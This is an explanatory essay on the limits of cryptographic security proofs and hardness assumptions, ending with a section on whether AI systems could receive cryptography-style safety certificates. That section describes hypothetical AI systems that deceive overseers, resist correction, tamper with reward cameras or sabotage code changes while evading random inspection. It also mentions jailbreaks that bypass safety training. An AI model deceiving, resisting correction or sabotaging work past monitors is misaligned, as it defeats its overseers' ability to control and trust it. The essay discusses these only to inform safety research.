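One of the ten is OAEP, a way of padding messages for RSA that Mihir Bellare and Rogaway published in 1994. Their proof was supposed to show that OAEP resists attackers who can ask for decryptions, when used with RSA or any other function of the same general type. Seven years later Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof and gave evidence that no proof could cover every such function. Other cryptographers soon proved that OAEP is secure with RSA itself, so users of RSA didn't have to change anything, although the new proof gives a weaker guarantee for the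 same key size.

### Attacks outside the definition

A correct proof may describe a slightly different system from the one people use. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each picks a secret number, multiplies a public point on an elliptic curve by it, and sends the other the resulting point (x, y). Both devices then display six digits computed from a hash of the values they exchanged, and the owner confirms that the digits match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this check protects against an attacker who alters the messages between the devices.

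Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann found an attack that worked on every implementation. As Koblitz and Menezes explain, the real protocol puts only the x coordinates into the hash, so an attacker can change both y coordinates to 0 without affecting the six digits. The altered points lie on different curves, where adding either point to itself gives zero, so multiplying it by any even number does too. If both devices picked even secret numbers, which happens a quarter of the time, they end up with the key 0. Lindell's proof had treated each point as a single abstract object and put the whole point into the hash, which would have exposed the change.

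Security proofs for TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, have twice failed to cover attacks that worked in practice. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that TLS's way of combining encryption with authentication was secure, but his model left out the padding added to fill the last block. Two years later researchers decrypted messages by finding out whether a server had rejected them because of the padding or for another reason. The designers changed the protocol, and in 2011 Kenneth Paterson and two colleagues proved the new version secure as long as the server never reveals why a decryption failed. In 2013 Paterson and Nadhem AlFardan showed that small differences in timing reveal the reason.

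Definitions can also become inadequate when people find new uses for a scheme. The standard definition of a secure signature, which dates from 1984, requires that nobody but Alice can sign a new message under her key, but it does not rule out Bob creating a new key of his own under which Alice's existing signature is also valid.

In the RSA example used earlier for faults, the public key was 1649 with exponent 5, and the signature on the message 2 was 1035. If this is Alice's key, Bob can create a key of his own under which her signature is also valid. He chooses primes for which discrete logarithms are easy to compute, here 59 and 61, and solves for the exponent, which is 151. He then publishes the key 3599, which is 59 × 61, with that exponent. Alice's signature is valid under his key because 1035^151 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3599. If the message is a winning lottery number, Bob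 can claim that the ticket is his.

In 2015 Andrew Ayer found that an attack of this kind worked against a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, the most popular issuer of web certificates. The attack would have let someone obtain a certificate for any website, but the developers fixed the protocol before deploying it. Requiring every RSA user to have the same public exponent also prevents the attack on RSA signatures, but the 1984 definition doesn't include this requirement.

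### Hash functions as random oracles

Alice's RSA signature on a long message m is a number s such that s^e and the message's hash, h(m), leave the same remainder when divided by N. Cryptographers would like to prove that anyone who can forge such signatures can also break RSA, but they don't know how to prove this for a real hash function. In 1993 Bellare and Rogaway proposed the random oracle model as a way around this problem. It replaces the hash function with an imaginary oracle that answers each new question with a fresh random number and each repeated question with the same number as before. The attacker can learn a hash only by asking the oracle for it.

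The proof works because the reduction can take the oracle's place and choose the hashes itself. Suppose a tester has a program that forges signatures and wants to use it to break RSA by finding a number s with s^e = y modulo N, for a given y. The tester runs the forger and answers its queries. For most messages, the tester picks a random number r and gives r^e modulo N as the hash. This hash looks random, and the tester can supply r if the forger requests a signature on that message. For one message, chosen at random, the tester gives y as the hash. If the forger forges a signature on that message, the signature is s.

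A real hash function is a short public program, so an attacker can study its code. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi showed in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998) that some schemes are secure in the random oracle model but insecure with any real hash function. They add a trap to a secure signature scheme. Before signing a message, Alice's device runs the message as a program, with the message's own text as input. If the output equals the message's hash, the device reveals her secret key.

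In the random oracle model the trap is harmless. The oracle picks the hash at random, so if hashes are 256 bits long, a program's output matches with probability 2^−256. Eve can't ask for the hash and write it into the program, because this changes the program and gives it a new hash. With a real hash function, though, Eve can submit the function's own code. When the device runs this code on its own text, the output is the hash of that text, so Eve gets the key. Changing the hash function doesn't help Alice, because Eve can submit the new function's code. Some programs would take too long for the device to run, so in Canetti and colleagues' construction Eve also sends a short proof of the result, which the device can check quickly.

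Nobody would build such a trap by accident, and later counterexamples were also artificial. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found one closer to practice. It affects the Fiat–Shamir method, which many blockchain systems use to turn interactive proofs into proofs that anybody can check later. In an interactive proof, the prover commits to claims, such as the result of a long computation, and the verifier tests them with a random challenge. Under Fiat–Shamir, the prover calculates the challenge by hashing the claims. If the hash function were a random oracle, a cheating prover would almost never get a challenge that its false claims could pass.

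In a simplified version of the attack, a program outputs two numbers. The verifier treats them as the heights of a straight line at x = 0 and x = 1, and checks the line's height at a single random point r. Two different lines meet at most once, so if r has enough possible values, this check almost always exposes a false claim. But Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov's program gets r by calculating the hash itself. If r is 30, the program outputs 30 and 29, and the prover falsely claims that the outputs were 0 and 0. The true line has height 30 − x, which is 0 at the point the verifier checks, so the false claim passes.

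They built such a program for every possible hash function, in a widely studied proof system used in practice. They also showed how to rewrite any program so that it does the same job but allows a false proof of any output the attacker wants. The danger is therefore greatest where attackers can supply the program as well as the proof. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* describes the situation as only slightly less weird than in earlier counterexamples, and practical attacks as unlikely.

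### Loose reductions

In the proof for RSA signatures, the tester must guess which of the forger's hash questions will matter. If the forger asks 2^60 questions, the guess is right about once in 2^60 tries, so the tester should expect to run the forger about 2^60 times. Cryptographers call a reduction loose when it multiplies the attacker's work by a large factor like this.

Suppose the key size is chosen so that breaking RSA takes 2^128 operations. A forger that takes T operations can be used to break RSA in about 2^60 × T operations, so T must be at least 2^68. The scheme may be labelled as having 128 bits of security, but the proof supports only 68. At 10^18 operations a second, 2^68 operations take about five minutes.

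The lower figure doesn't mean that a five-minute attack exists, and a better proof may raise the figure. Jean-Sébastien Coron found such a proof for RSA signatures, in which the loss depends on how many signatures the forger sees instead of how many hashes it computes. If Alice signs 2^30 messages, the proven security rises to 98 bits. Designers can also compensate for the loss with longer keys. To prove 128 bits after a loss of 2^60, they would need a problem that takes 2^188 operations to solve. According to Koblitz and Menezes, standards bodies generally ignore the loss when they recommend key sizes.

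Attackers can sometimes exploit the gap between what a proof guarantees and the security a scheme is meant to have. MQDSS, a signature scheme in the same NIST competition as Rainbow and SIKE, had a proof that described only how its security grows with key size. Its designers chose parameters for 128-bit security based on the best known attacks on the underlying problem. In 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature in about 2^95 operations, roughly 9 billion times fewer than the intended 2^128. The theorem was still true, because it did not guarantee any level of security at that key size.

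A mistake in a proof can also hide how loose it is. The designers of the signature scheme XMSS-T published a tight proof, one with almost no loss. Chris Peikert noticed that the proof assumed that no output of a certain function comes from exactly one input. For a random function, about 37 per cent of possible outputs come from exactly one input. The obvious repair was easy but could loosen the proof by a factor of about 2^60. SPHINCS+, a scheme that NIST later standardised, had inherited the error, and Andreas Hülsing and Mikhail Kudinov published a new tight proof in 2022. The reductions that link random lattice problems to the worst case are even looser.

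### Are the proofs worth having?

Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes have argued for two decades that cryptographers trust security proofs too much. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), they wrote that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing and misleading papers.

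Their best argument is that pursuing proofs can make systems less secure. Krawczyk designed a faster version of a protocol for agreeing on keys and left out a check that the proof didn't seem to need. Earlier designers had included that check to stop a known attack, and some versions of the new protocol were vulnerable to that attack. In another case, cryptographers altered RSA signatures to avoid relying on a random oracle. The new scheme let Bob claim Alice's signature as his own, which he can't do with ordinary RSA signatures if everyone has the same exponent.

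Koblitz and Menezes also blame the way cryptographers publish. Authors rush to meet conference deadlines and put their proofs in appendices that reviewers aren't expected to read. Other people then see the word "proved" and stop looking for attacks. Koblitz and Menezes would keep proofs, which they credit with making designers more precise and ruling out some kinds of attack. But they would prefer to call them arguments, and to rely more on sound engineering and attempts to break the schemes.

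In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), Goldreich replied that rigour matters more in cryptography than in any other field. Engineers usually design for normal conditions, which they know from experience. An attacker deliberately creates abnormal conditions after the designer has finished. The designer's intuition is therefore a poor guide, and only an argument that covers every strategy within the attacker's means is enough. Goldreich thinks that people often blame proofs for faults in the definitions, and that mistakes in proofs are a reason to check them more carefully.

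Goldreich also warns against dismissing a counterexample because it is contrived. Chosen-ciphertext attacks once seemed contrived, until they harmed real systems. The two sides disagree most sharply about the random oracle model. Goldreich would abolish it because he thinks too many people mistake a sanity check for evidence of security. Koblitz and Menezes reply that, in more than two decades, it had failed only for schemes that break obvious rules of good design. The 2025 attack weakens that defence because it involved a real proof system, although the program was contrived. Shai Halevi, who found the 1998 counterexample with Goldreich and Ran Canetti, took a middle position, preferring standards with random-oracle proofs to standards with no proof.

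OCB2 offers some support to both sides. As Goldreich's argument suggests, a serious attempt to prove the missing step would have exposed the attack. But for 14 years almost everyone, including the committee that standardised the scheme, took the proof on trust, which is what Koblitz and Menezes had warned about. Goldreich also claims, plausibly but without giving a count, that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often than those with clear definitions and rigorous analysis.

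### Checking proofs by machine

Computers can check the reasoning in a security proof, as they check proofs about code. A proof assistant would not have accepted Rogaway's proof without a proof that OCB2 always obeys the rule about masks, which is impossible because OCB2 sometimes breaks it. A machine-checked proof can also track the exact loss in a reduction. This doesn't make a loose reduction tighter, but it makes an error like the one in XMSS-T much harder to miss.

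In 2021 Koblitz and Menezes still doubted that machine-checked security proofs would save effort or that cryptographers would widely adopt them. By 2024 researchers had produced such proofs for ML-KEM and SPHINCS+.

An attack on TLS 1.3 shows what such tools can miss. Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found it in 2019, in a mode where two devices share a secret key in advance. An automated analysis and a set of handwritten proofs had already covered this mode. If a device can act as both client and server with the same key, an attacker can send the device's own messages back to it. The device then connects to itself but treats the connection as one to the other device. The earlier work had implicitly assumed that each holder of a key would keep to one role.

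People still have to decide whether the theorem guarantees what users need. Lindell's Bluetooth proof was correct but irrelevant to the protocol that devices ran, and machine-checking it would not have changed that. Goldreich gives a more extreme example. Some texts have defined an encryption scheme as secure if no attacker can find the secret key, even after seeing many messages with their encryptions. A scheme that ignores the key and sends every message unencrypted meets this definition, and a proof assistant would confirm that it does.

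## Why do cryptographers trust guarantees that rest on conjectures?

Assumptions have failed, devices leak information and published proofs contain mistakes, yet most cryptographers prefer a scheme with a conditional proof to one without. Part of the reason is that there are too many encryption and signature schemes for experts to attack each one thoroughly. If fifty schemes have proofs that breaking them would require factoring large numbers, experts can concentrate on factoring, and every failed attempt is evidence that all fifty are secure.

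Barak (2017) estimates in *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography* that fewer than 30 of the nearly 800 pages in Goldreich's standard textbook deal with concrete assumptions. Most of the other pages show how to build one cryptographic tool from another. This means that users have to know which assumption they depend on. Goldreich (2013) insists in *On Cryptographic Assumptions* that theorists should never claim to have a secure scheme without adding "assuming A". People who deploy the scheme assume even more, because they also choose a key size and estimate what computing power costs.

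An attack on the underlying problem would at least teach people something, while an attack on one particular cipher would be much less useful, except for spying or theft. Suppose a program generates data from hidden settings, and there is enough data to determine them. Barak explains that if recovering the settings is hard for even one such program, one-way functions exist. So if one-way functions did not exist, efficient algorithms could solve a huge range of machine learning problems.

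### Assumptions that people can test

A reduction is useful only if its assumption is easier to judge than the scheme itself. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Naor imagines Alice telling Bob about her new signature scheme, which has remarkably short signatures. She says it is secure if nobody who has seen many of its signatures can produce a new one. Her assumption just restates the claim that the scheme is secure.

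Naor proposed classifying assumptions by how easily someone could show they are false. Ideally, the designer publishes a short puzzle that an attacker can solve if the assumption is false, and anyone can quickly check the answer. For factoring, people can check the answer by multiplying the two prime factors, but a single published number may not be an adequate test. The assumption may be false even if an attacker can factor only one key in a billion, and that attacker would almost certainly fail to factor the published number.

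Naor found a much shorter puzzle than a list of several billion numbers. The designer publishes a simple hash function and a target value, and the attacker may factor any number of the right form that hashes to the target. If several billion numbers hash to it, the attacker can go through them until he finds a weak one. The designer doesn't need to know the factors of any of them.

| Assumption | How an attacker could refute it | Naor's category |
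|---|---|---|
| Factoring is hard | Solve one short puzzle | Efficiently falsifiable |
| RSA is hard to invert | Solve one of a long list of puzzles | Falsifiable |
| AES is a secure block cipher | Hand over an attack program for a judge to run | Somewhat falsifiable |
| Knowledge of exponent | No known way | None of these |

The knowledge-of-exponent assumption concerns two public numbers, g and h, where h is g raised to a secret power. Anyone can choose a number z and output g^z and h^z. The assumption is that this is essentially the only way to produce such a pair, so for every program that outputs one, there is a similar program that also outputs z. To refute it, an attacker would have to show that no program can extract z, which is itself a claim that something is hard, so the assumption could be false without anybody being able to show it.

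Alice's assumption about her signatures is somewhat falsifiable, because a judge can run a forger's program and check the result. Being testable is therefore not enough. In 2015 Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai, worried by the growing number of complicated new assumptions, argued that cryptographers should rely on assumptions that are independent of the schemes they support. Factoring meets this condition, since mathematicians had studied it for centuries before anyone used it in a cipher.

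AES does badly by both standards, even though cryptographers trust it more than almost anything else. Naor points out that nobody has found a simpler assumption to base such ciphers on than that they are secure. Ciphers with better foundations exist, but they are several orders of magnitude slower. Naor called designing a fast cipher with an efficiently falsifiable assumption the most outstanding open problem in this area. He also acknowledged that the classification ignores how long people have tried to break a scheme, and the main reason to trust AES is that it has survived years of such attempts. An assumption can also be false even if it classifies well. Anyone could have tested the security of Merkle and Hellman's knapsack cryptosystem with a short puzzle, which Shamir's attack would have solved.

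### How many foundations there are

Secret-key cryptography needs only a one-way function, and there are many candidates. Barak writes that "you can't throw a rock without hitting a one-way function". Combining enough simple operations usually produces one, unless the operations have some special property such as linearity. Candidates include block ciphers, hash functions, and problems about networks, logical formulas and noisy equations.

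One of these is the planted clique problem. In a network of a million people where a coin toss decides whether each pair are friends, the largest group of mutual friends will have about 33 members. The problem is to find a larger group that was added afterward, for example by picking 200 people at random and making them all friends with one another. No published algorithm can find such a group in polynomial time unless its size is at least around the square root of the number of people, here 1,000. If the problem really is hard, the procedure that turns random bits into a network with an added group is a one-way function, or at least a weak one, which cryptographers know how to strengthen.

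Public-key encryption has a much narrower base. Barak counts only two well-studied families of problems that support it:

- the algebraic family, which includes factoring and discrete logarithms, with their elliptic-curve versions;
- the geometric family, which includes lattices and error-correcting codes.

Shor's quantum algorithm breaks the main schemes in the algebraic family. That leaves the geometric family, where attacks in 2026 asymptotically weakened both McEliece and structured lattices. Barak mentions other proposals, but people have studied them less, and some resemble the two main families. Barak admits that the division between the families is partly a matter of judgment, since lattices also have algebraic structure.

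Barak illustrates how much confidence in public-key cryptography owes to history by imagining that a mathematician had found fast algorithms for factoring and discrete logarithms in December 1977. Researchers might then have concluded that public-key encryption was too good to be true and treated every later proposal as insecure until proven otherwise, even though the evidence about lattices would have been the same as it is now.

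It would help if cryptographers could build public-key encryption from any one-way function. Ralph Merkle found a way to do this in the 1970s, but with a weak guarantee. Suppose a one-way function f has a trillion possible inputs:

1. Bob picks a million inputs at random, keeps them secret, and publishes their outputs.
2. Alice tries random inputs until she gets an output on Bob's list, which takes about a million tries. She tells Bob which output it was.
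3. Bob looks up the matching input, so he and Alice now share a secret. Eve has to search through up to a trillion inputs to find it.

Eve's work grows only as the square of Alice's and Bob's. To make her try 2^128 inputs, they would each have to compute about 2^64 outputs, and Bob's list would fill roughly 300 million one-terabyte disks. Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed in 1989 that no method can do much better if it uses f only as a black box, and Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody later proved that Merkle's squared gap is the best possible for such methods. A better method would have to use some structure in f, and attackers have exploited structure in other public-key schemes.

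### Longer keys and combined schemes

Cryptographers don't have to rely entirely on one assumption being exactly right. The simplest precaution is to use longer keys than known attacks require. If the best known attack on a scheme takes 2^192 operations and somebody finds one that is 4 billion times faster, the new attack still takes about 2^160 operations.

Secret-key ciphers can easily be given large security margins. Barak notes that a secure block cipher is much easier to design if users accept one that is 100 times slower, for example with 1,000 rounds instead of 10. Public-key schemes are less flexible. Barak warns that even a moderate improvement in attacks on lattices could require squaring the key size. The smallest version of ML-KEM has a public key of 6,400 bits, and squaring that gives about 5 megabytes, which a browser would have to send for each new connection. Barak suggests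 that people might then share keys with only a few large companies and governments, and smaller companies would have to route their traffic through them. Longer keys also don't help against every attack, and no practical key length would have protected SIKE from the one that broke it.

Another precaution is to use two schemes at once. In a hybrid, Alice and Bob agree on a key k₁ by one method and a key k₂ by another, then encrypt their messages with k₁ ⊕ k₂. If Eve breaks the first method completely, she knows k₁, but k₂ still looks random to her, so k₁ ⊕ k₂ does too.

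*KEM Combiners* (Giacon, Heuer and Poettering, 2018) turns this into a reduction. Suppose Eve has a program that can tell the combined key from random bits. A tester who wants to break only the second method runs the first one herself, so she knows k₁. She receives a string t that is either k₂ or random, and gives k₁ ⊕ t to Eve's program. The program's answer is right about t exactly as often as it is about the combined key. The same reduction works with the two methods exchanged, so Eve has to break both.

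This argument covers an eavesdropper who only listens. In the chosen-ciphertext game, Eve may also ask for the key for any ciphertext except the one she is attacking. Suppose the broken method accepts two different ciphertexts for the same k₁. Eve swaps one for the other, so the whole ciphertext counts as new, and asks for its key. She gets k₁ ⊕ k₂, the key she wanted, so the hybrid fails even though only one of its methods is broken.

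The repair is to make the final key depend on everything Alice sent. If c stands for both ciphertexts together and F is a pseudorandom function, Alice and Bob can use

F(k₁, c) ⊕ F(k₂, c).

Changing any part of c now gives an unrelated key, as long as at least one of the two methods resists chosen-ciphertext attacks. The guarantee also needs F to be secure, but the security of secret-key tools like F has much more varied support than that of public-key encryption.

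Many web connections already combine elliptic-curve key exchange with ML-KEM. If each had a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be only 1 per cent. But failures often have a common cause. A quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve part of every such hybrid at once. The same device also usually generates both keys, so a fault in its random number generator, like Debian's, could expose both.

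Some tasks are harder to protect in this way. In oblivious transfer, a sender has two secrets and a receiver learns only one of them, without the sender finding out which. Protocols that let people compute with private data use it as a basic component. A broken scheme can expose either person, so adding a second scheme to protect one may expose the other. *On Robust Combiners for Oblivious Transfer and Other Primitives* (Harnik, Kilian and colleagues, 2005) proved that the usual kind of combination can't work for two candidate schemes. The paper also gives an efficient method for three candidates, but at least two of them must be secure.

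### A function that is one-way if any function is

In 1987 Leonid Levin took the idea of combining candidates to its limit and found a function that is one-way, in a weak sense, if one-way functions exist at all. Kojevnikov and Nikolenko (2008), in *New Combinatorial Complete One-Way Functions*, state it in one line:

f(M, x) = (M, M(x)).

The function takes a program M and some data x as input. It runs M on x, stopping after roughly the square of the input's length in steps, and outputs M with the result. The time limit doesn't exclude slower one-way functions, because padding their inputs with unused bits makes them fast enough relative to their input length.

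Suppose some program computes a true one-way function. A random M will be that program with a small probability that stays the same as x gets longer. When it is, Eve has to invert the true one-way function, so she fails on at least a small fraction of f's inputs. Designers can then build a function that she can almost never invert by evaluating f on many independent inputs at once.

Levin's function therefore depends only on the existence of some one-way function, not on a particular conjecture about factoring or lattices. Kojevnikov and Nikolenko note that it is useless in practice. Harnik and colleagues describe a similar construction that also covers public-key encryption. At security parameter n, it combines all programs of at most log₂ n bits. If the shortest secure program has 1,000 bits, the construction doesn't include it until n reaches 2^1000. No computer could run the construction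 at that size, and nobody knows how long the shortest secure program is.

Levin (2003), in *The Tale of One-Way Functions*, replaced the programs with a puzzle about square tiles that must match where they touch. The function starts with a row of symbols and a set of tiles, fills a square for as long as exactly one tile fits, and outputs the top row. The tiling function is more natural to study, but it still gives no assurance at any particular key size.

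### Replacing a scheme that fails

Engineers can also design systems that let them change the algorithm quickly. This protects future messages if a replacement is ready and every device gets the update, but it doesn't protect ciphertexts that Eve has already recorded. The RSA-129 message, for example, was 17 years old when it was decrypted.

Suppose a hospital's messages must stay secret for ten years, and replacing its encryption will take five. If the hospital starts now and a practical attack appears in twelve years, it will have finished seven years earlier. But an eavesdropper who recorded messages from the third, fourth and fifth years will be able to read them while they still need to be secret. A hybrid protects recorded messages as long as one of its parts remains unbroken, but the hospital has to use it from the start. Signatures are less exposed, because an attack discovered tomorrow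 doesn't help anyone forge a signature that the recipient checked yesterday.

Supporting several algorithms creates another risk, because an attacker may be able to force the use of the weakest. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make many browsers and web servers fall back to 512-bit keys, a relic of US export rules from the 1990s. Their owners had better algorithms available but had never removed the old ones.

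After the attack on structured lattices in November 2026, CIRG, the panel of cryptographers that assessed it, recommended hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and systems that can switch schemes quickly. It also urged NIST and other standards bodies to prioritize additional public-key schemes with diverse designs, even if they are less efficient.

The loss of efficiency can be large. ML-KEM's smallest public key is 800 bytes, while the smallest is 9,616 bytes in FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, and 261,120 bytes in Classic McEliece. All three schemes belong to Barak's geometric family, so even a hybrid of all three would be less diverse than it looks. Each additional scheme also adds code that could contain mistakes and leaves experts less time to study the others.

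### What needs no conjecture

A few tasks have unconditional guarantees, which hold even if P = NP. Naor lists the one-time pad, authentication with a one-time key, and joint computation when most participants are honest and have private lines to one another.

Authentication shows whether somebody has changed a message, which the one-time pad can't do. Alice and Bob agree on a prime p and share two secret random numbers, a and b, both less than p. To authenticate a message m, which is also a number less than p, Alice adds the tag

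t = am + b (modulo p).

For example, if p is 101, a is 37 and b is 52, the message 20 has the tag 85. If Eve wants to change the message to 21, she needs the tag 85 + a. But the tag she has seen fits every possible value of a equally well, because each has a matching b, so she can only guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right. With a prime near 2^128, her chance is about 2^−128 however powerful her computer is.

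If Alice uses the same key for two messages, Eve can subtract the tags and calculate a. Alice can safely reuse a if she picks a new b for every message. A variant of the method authenticates messages of almost any length with a key this short, so unconditional authentication needs far less key than unconditional secrecy. But Alice and Bob still have to share the keys in advance. Common internet protocols use the same kind of tag but generate b with a cipher, so their security depends on the conjecture again.

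Secret sharing protects stored data. To divide the secret 42 among three people, a dealer chooses a random slope, say 15, and gives them the heights of the line 42 + 15x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 57, 72 and 87. Any two people can draw the line and read off the secret, which is its height at 0. One person alone learns nothing about the secret if the dealer works modulo a prime, because every possible secret fits that person's share with some slope. Shamir, who published the method in 1979, used curves of higher degree to require more people. Each share is as large as the secret, and the method gives no protection if too many holders collude.

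People can also compute with shared secrets. To add two secrets, each of the three holders adds their own two shares. Multiplication is harder. Suppose the secrets 3 and 4 are on the lines 3 + 2x and 4 + x, so the holders have the shares 5, 7, 9 and 5, 6, 7. Each holder multiplies their two shares, which gives 25, 42 and 63. These are points on a parabola whose height at 0 is 12, the product of the secrets. The holders can calculate it as 3 × 25 − 3 × 42 + 63.

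They now need three points instead of two, and another multiplication would require even more. To get back to a straight line, each holder splits their product into new shares and sends them to the others, who combine them by the same formula. Multiplication is also why most participants must be honest. Hiding a secret from t people takes a curve of degree t, and the product of two such curves has degree 2t, which takes 2t + 1 points to determine. The t people who might collude must therefore be fewer than half of the participants.

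Such a protocol doesn't rely on a mathematical conjecture, but it assumes that most participants are honest. It also needs messages for every multiplication, further checks against participants who send false numbers, and private lines, which need one-time pads or physical protection. It can't help a customer and a bank who distrust each other, because if one of them cheats, there is no honest majority. Harnik and colleagues note that unconditional oblivious transfer between two people is impossible. For tasks like this, cryptographers therefore need a hardness assumption, special hardware or a trusted third party.

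### What surviving scrutiny is worth

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published two days after the US government warned about undisclosed weaknesses in current cryptography, argues that such discoveries should be welcome. Goldwasser holds that confidence in a system should come from its ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny and adapt to what people learn, not from the absence of attacks. AI gives researchers a new way to test assumptions and may help them find fundamental limits on what it takes to break a system. Goldwasser supports confidential disclosure of dangerous weaknesses but opposes slowing the research that finds them.

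Goldwasser shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, but also has a commercial interest, which the article discloses, as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells products for computing on encrypted data. When Barak surveyed the field in 2017, the only known ways to do such computing without restrictions relied on lattices or codes, so the company may well benefit if people keep trusting lattices and codes. Still, the article's technical claims about the November attack agree with CIRG's assessment.

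The main weakness in Goldwasser's argument is that a scheme has been tested only against the attacks people have tried, and a more capable attacker may find others, as happened with HAWK. The reductions still hold, but the evidence for their assumptions becomes weaker.

Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, observes that breaking one assumption or system can reduce trust in any other. Wikström still considers conditional proofs sound if people choose their assumptions carefully, but sees this risk as a further reason to study ways of combining schemes.

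Testing assumptions with the strongest available AI systems would answer part of the objection if the public learns the results. As long as Anthropic and OpenAI withhold some of their results, outsiders can't tell whether a particular older scheme has survived the companies' attacks or already failed.

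## What would an adversary-proof certificate for an AI system have to rest on?

A company that wants a guarantee for an AI system like the one a cryptographer gives for a cipher would need a certificate. This is an argument anyone can check, showing that the system won't misbehave on any input in a stated class, except with a stated small probability. Several researchers have proposed something like this, and many of them cite cryptography as a model, although they borrow different things from it.

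### What AI researchers take from cryptography

Some AI safety researchers mainly borrow cryptographers' way of thinking. A cryptographic scheme must withstand every attack an opponent can think of, so cryptographers assume that a new one is broken until it has survived a long period of attack. These researchers want to treat AI designs the same way, because a capable system with the wrong goal may search for loopholes as persistently as a codebreaker. They also prefer designs simple enough to analyse mathematically, since added complexity can weaken a system. For example, the reflector in the German Enigma machine sent every letter back through the wheels a second time, but it also prevented the machine from encrypting a letter as itself, which helped codebreakers.

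In *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes proposing a way to train AI, then looking for a plausible story in which it produces a system that deceives people and resists correction. For example, if people reward an AI for outcomes that look good on camera, it might learn to tamper with the cameras. Christiano rejects the method if he finds one such story, even if nobody knows how likely the story is. He compares this to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret, before they had definitions such as semantic security. He doesn't expect a literal proof of safety. The best result would be convincing arguments and some years of failing to find a story that breaks them. Researchers have roughly the same kind of evidence that factoring is hard.

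In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful hardware should run only programs that carry a formal proof of safety. An AI could write both the program and the proof, but people would supply the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of code. However intelligent the AI is, it can't prove a false theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro credit theoretical cryptography with showing how to define an adversary and prove things about it, and they want to extend its methods to physical devices such as drones and DNA synthesisers.

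Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that, because a computer has finitely many states, a safety property that has no proof must have a violation, which a capable AI may find. But a proof can exist and be far too long to write down. For example, if no program of up to a million bits can find AES-128 keys in fewer than 2^100 steps, one could prove it by running every such program on every key, but there are about 2^1,000,000 programs to try. Their hardware would also check digital signatures, so its guarantees would partly depend on the same kind of conjecture.

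*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The paper mentions cryptography only in passing and draws more on safety engineering. It notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory has since reduced the rate to below 0.4 per cent. Rivers and wind don't search for a bridge's weaknesses, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems will often face people or other AIs that do search for weaknesses.

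In the 2025 talk *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan says cryptography can contribute definitions, reductions, and the practice of asking what an adversary can see, what it wants and what counts as success. He describes cryptography as a field that puts theory first and prepares for the worst, and machine learning as empirical and optimistic. After describing several attacks on AI safeguards, he points out that researchers still have no definition of alignment.

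### The objection from RSA

Other AI safety researchers think that the search for guarantees misunderstands how security works. They point out that people trust even RSA only because nobody has found a fast way to factor large numbers, and a much more intelligent machine might find one. Security engineers usually try to make attacks harder rather than impossible, and combine several imperfect defences. On this view, reducing an AI system's failure rate from one in 1,000 cases to one in 10,000 is worthwhile even if nobody can prove anything about the remaining failures.

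Defenders of the analogy reply that cryptography has made great progress by aiming for rigorous guarantees under stated assumptions. Critics accept this but answer that encryption is only part of security, since somebody still has to keep the keys private, and that theory explains much less about deep learning than about ciphers.

RSA's guarantee is conditional, but the condition is unusually clear. Users know which problem has to be hard, and outsiders can attack that problem without access to anybody's system. The fact that nobody has yet made a particular chatbot misbehave is weaker assurance, because it doesn't identify anything simpler that people could test instead.

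### Comparing the parts

A cryptographic guarantee combines several things, and a trained neural network has a counterpart for only some of them.

| In cryptography | In a trained network |
|---|---|
| The defender draws a secret at random | Not in the weights, but possible in the checks around the network |
| Mathematics defines a break | Only for narrow tasks |
| A reduction links attacks to a studied problem | No counterpart in ordinary networks |
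| A longer key makes attacks much costlier | No known counterpart |
| A specification exists apart from the code | Only for narrow tasks |
| Users can replace a broken key or scheme | Partly, if the harm is reversible and the system accepts correction |

Alice draws her key independently of Eve's program, so Eve can't prepare for it. A network's weights come from training on data that resembles everyone else's, and attacks developed on one model often work on another, so hiding the weights gives less protection than hiding a key. If the adversary is the network itself, its weights can't hide anything from it the way a key hides a message from Eve.

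The people supervising an AI can still use secrets. Suppose an AI agent submits thousands of changes to a company's software, and reviewers inspect each one with probability 1 per cent, using fresh random numbers that they keep secret from the agent. An agent that sabotages 500 changes escapes every inspection with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent, however clever it is. The inspections help only if reviewers recognise sabotage when they see it. They also offer little protection if a single act can cause a disaster, because that act would escape inspection 99 times out of 100.

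Defining what counts as a break is harder for an AI system than for a cipher. In the encryption game, the adversary wins by guessing one bit, and the challenger can check the guess. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, so a formal version of the rule would need a very detailed model of the world. A rule that forbids only advice the chatbot believes to be harmful would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Simpler substitutes, such as banning certain words, tend to fail once someone optimises against them.

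A reduction would turn any successful attack on the AI into a solution to some problem that people have studied for years. An ordinary jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, reveals a weakness in that model but doesn't help anybody factor a number or find a short lattice vector. Failed attempts at factoring support every scheme that relies on its difficulty, but people learn little about one model by failing to jailbreak another.

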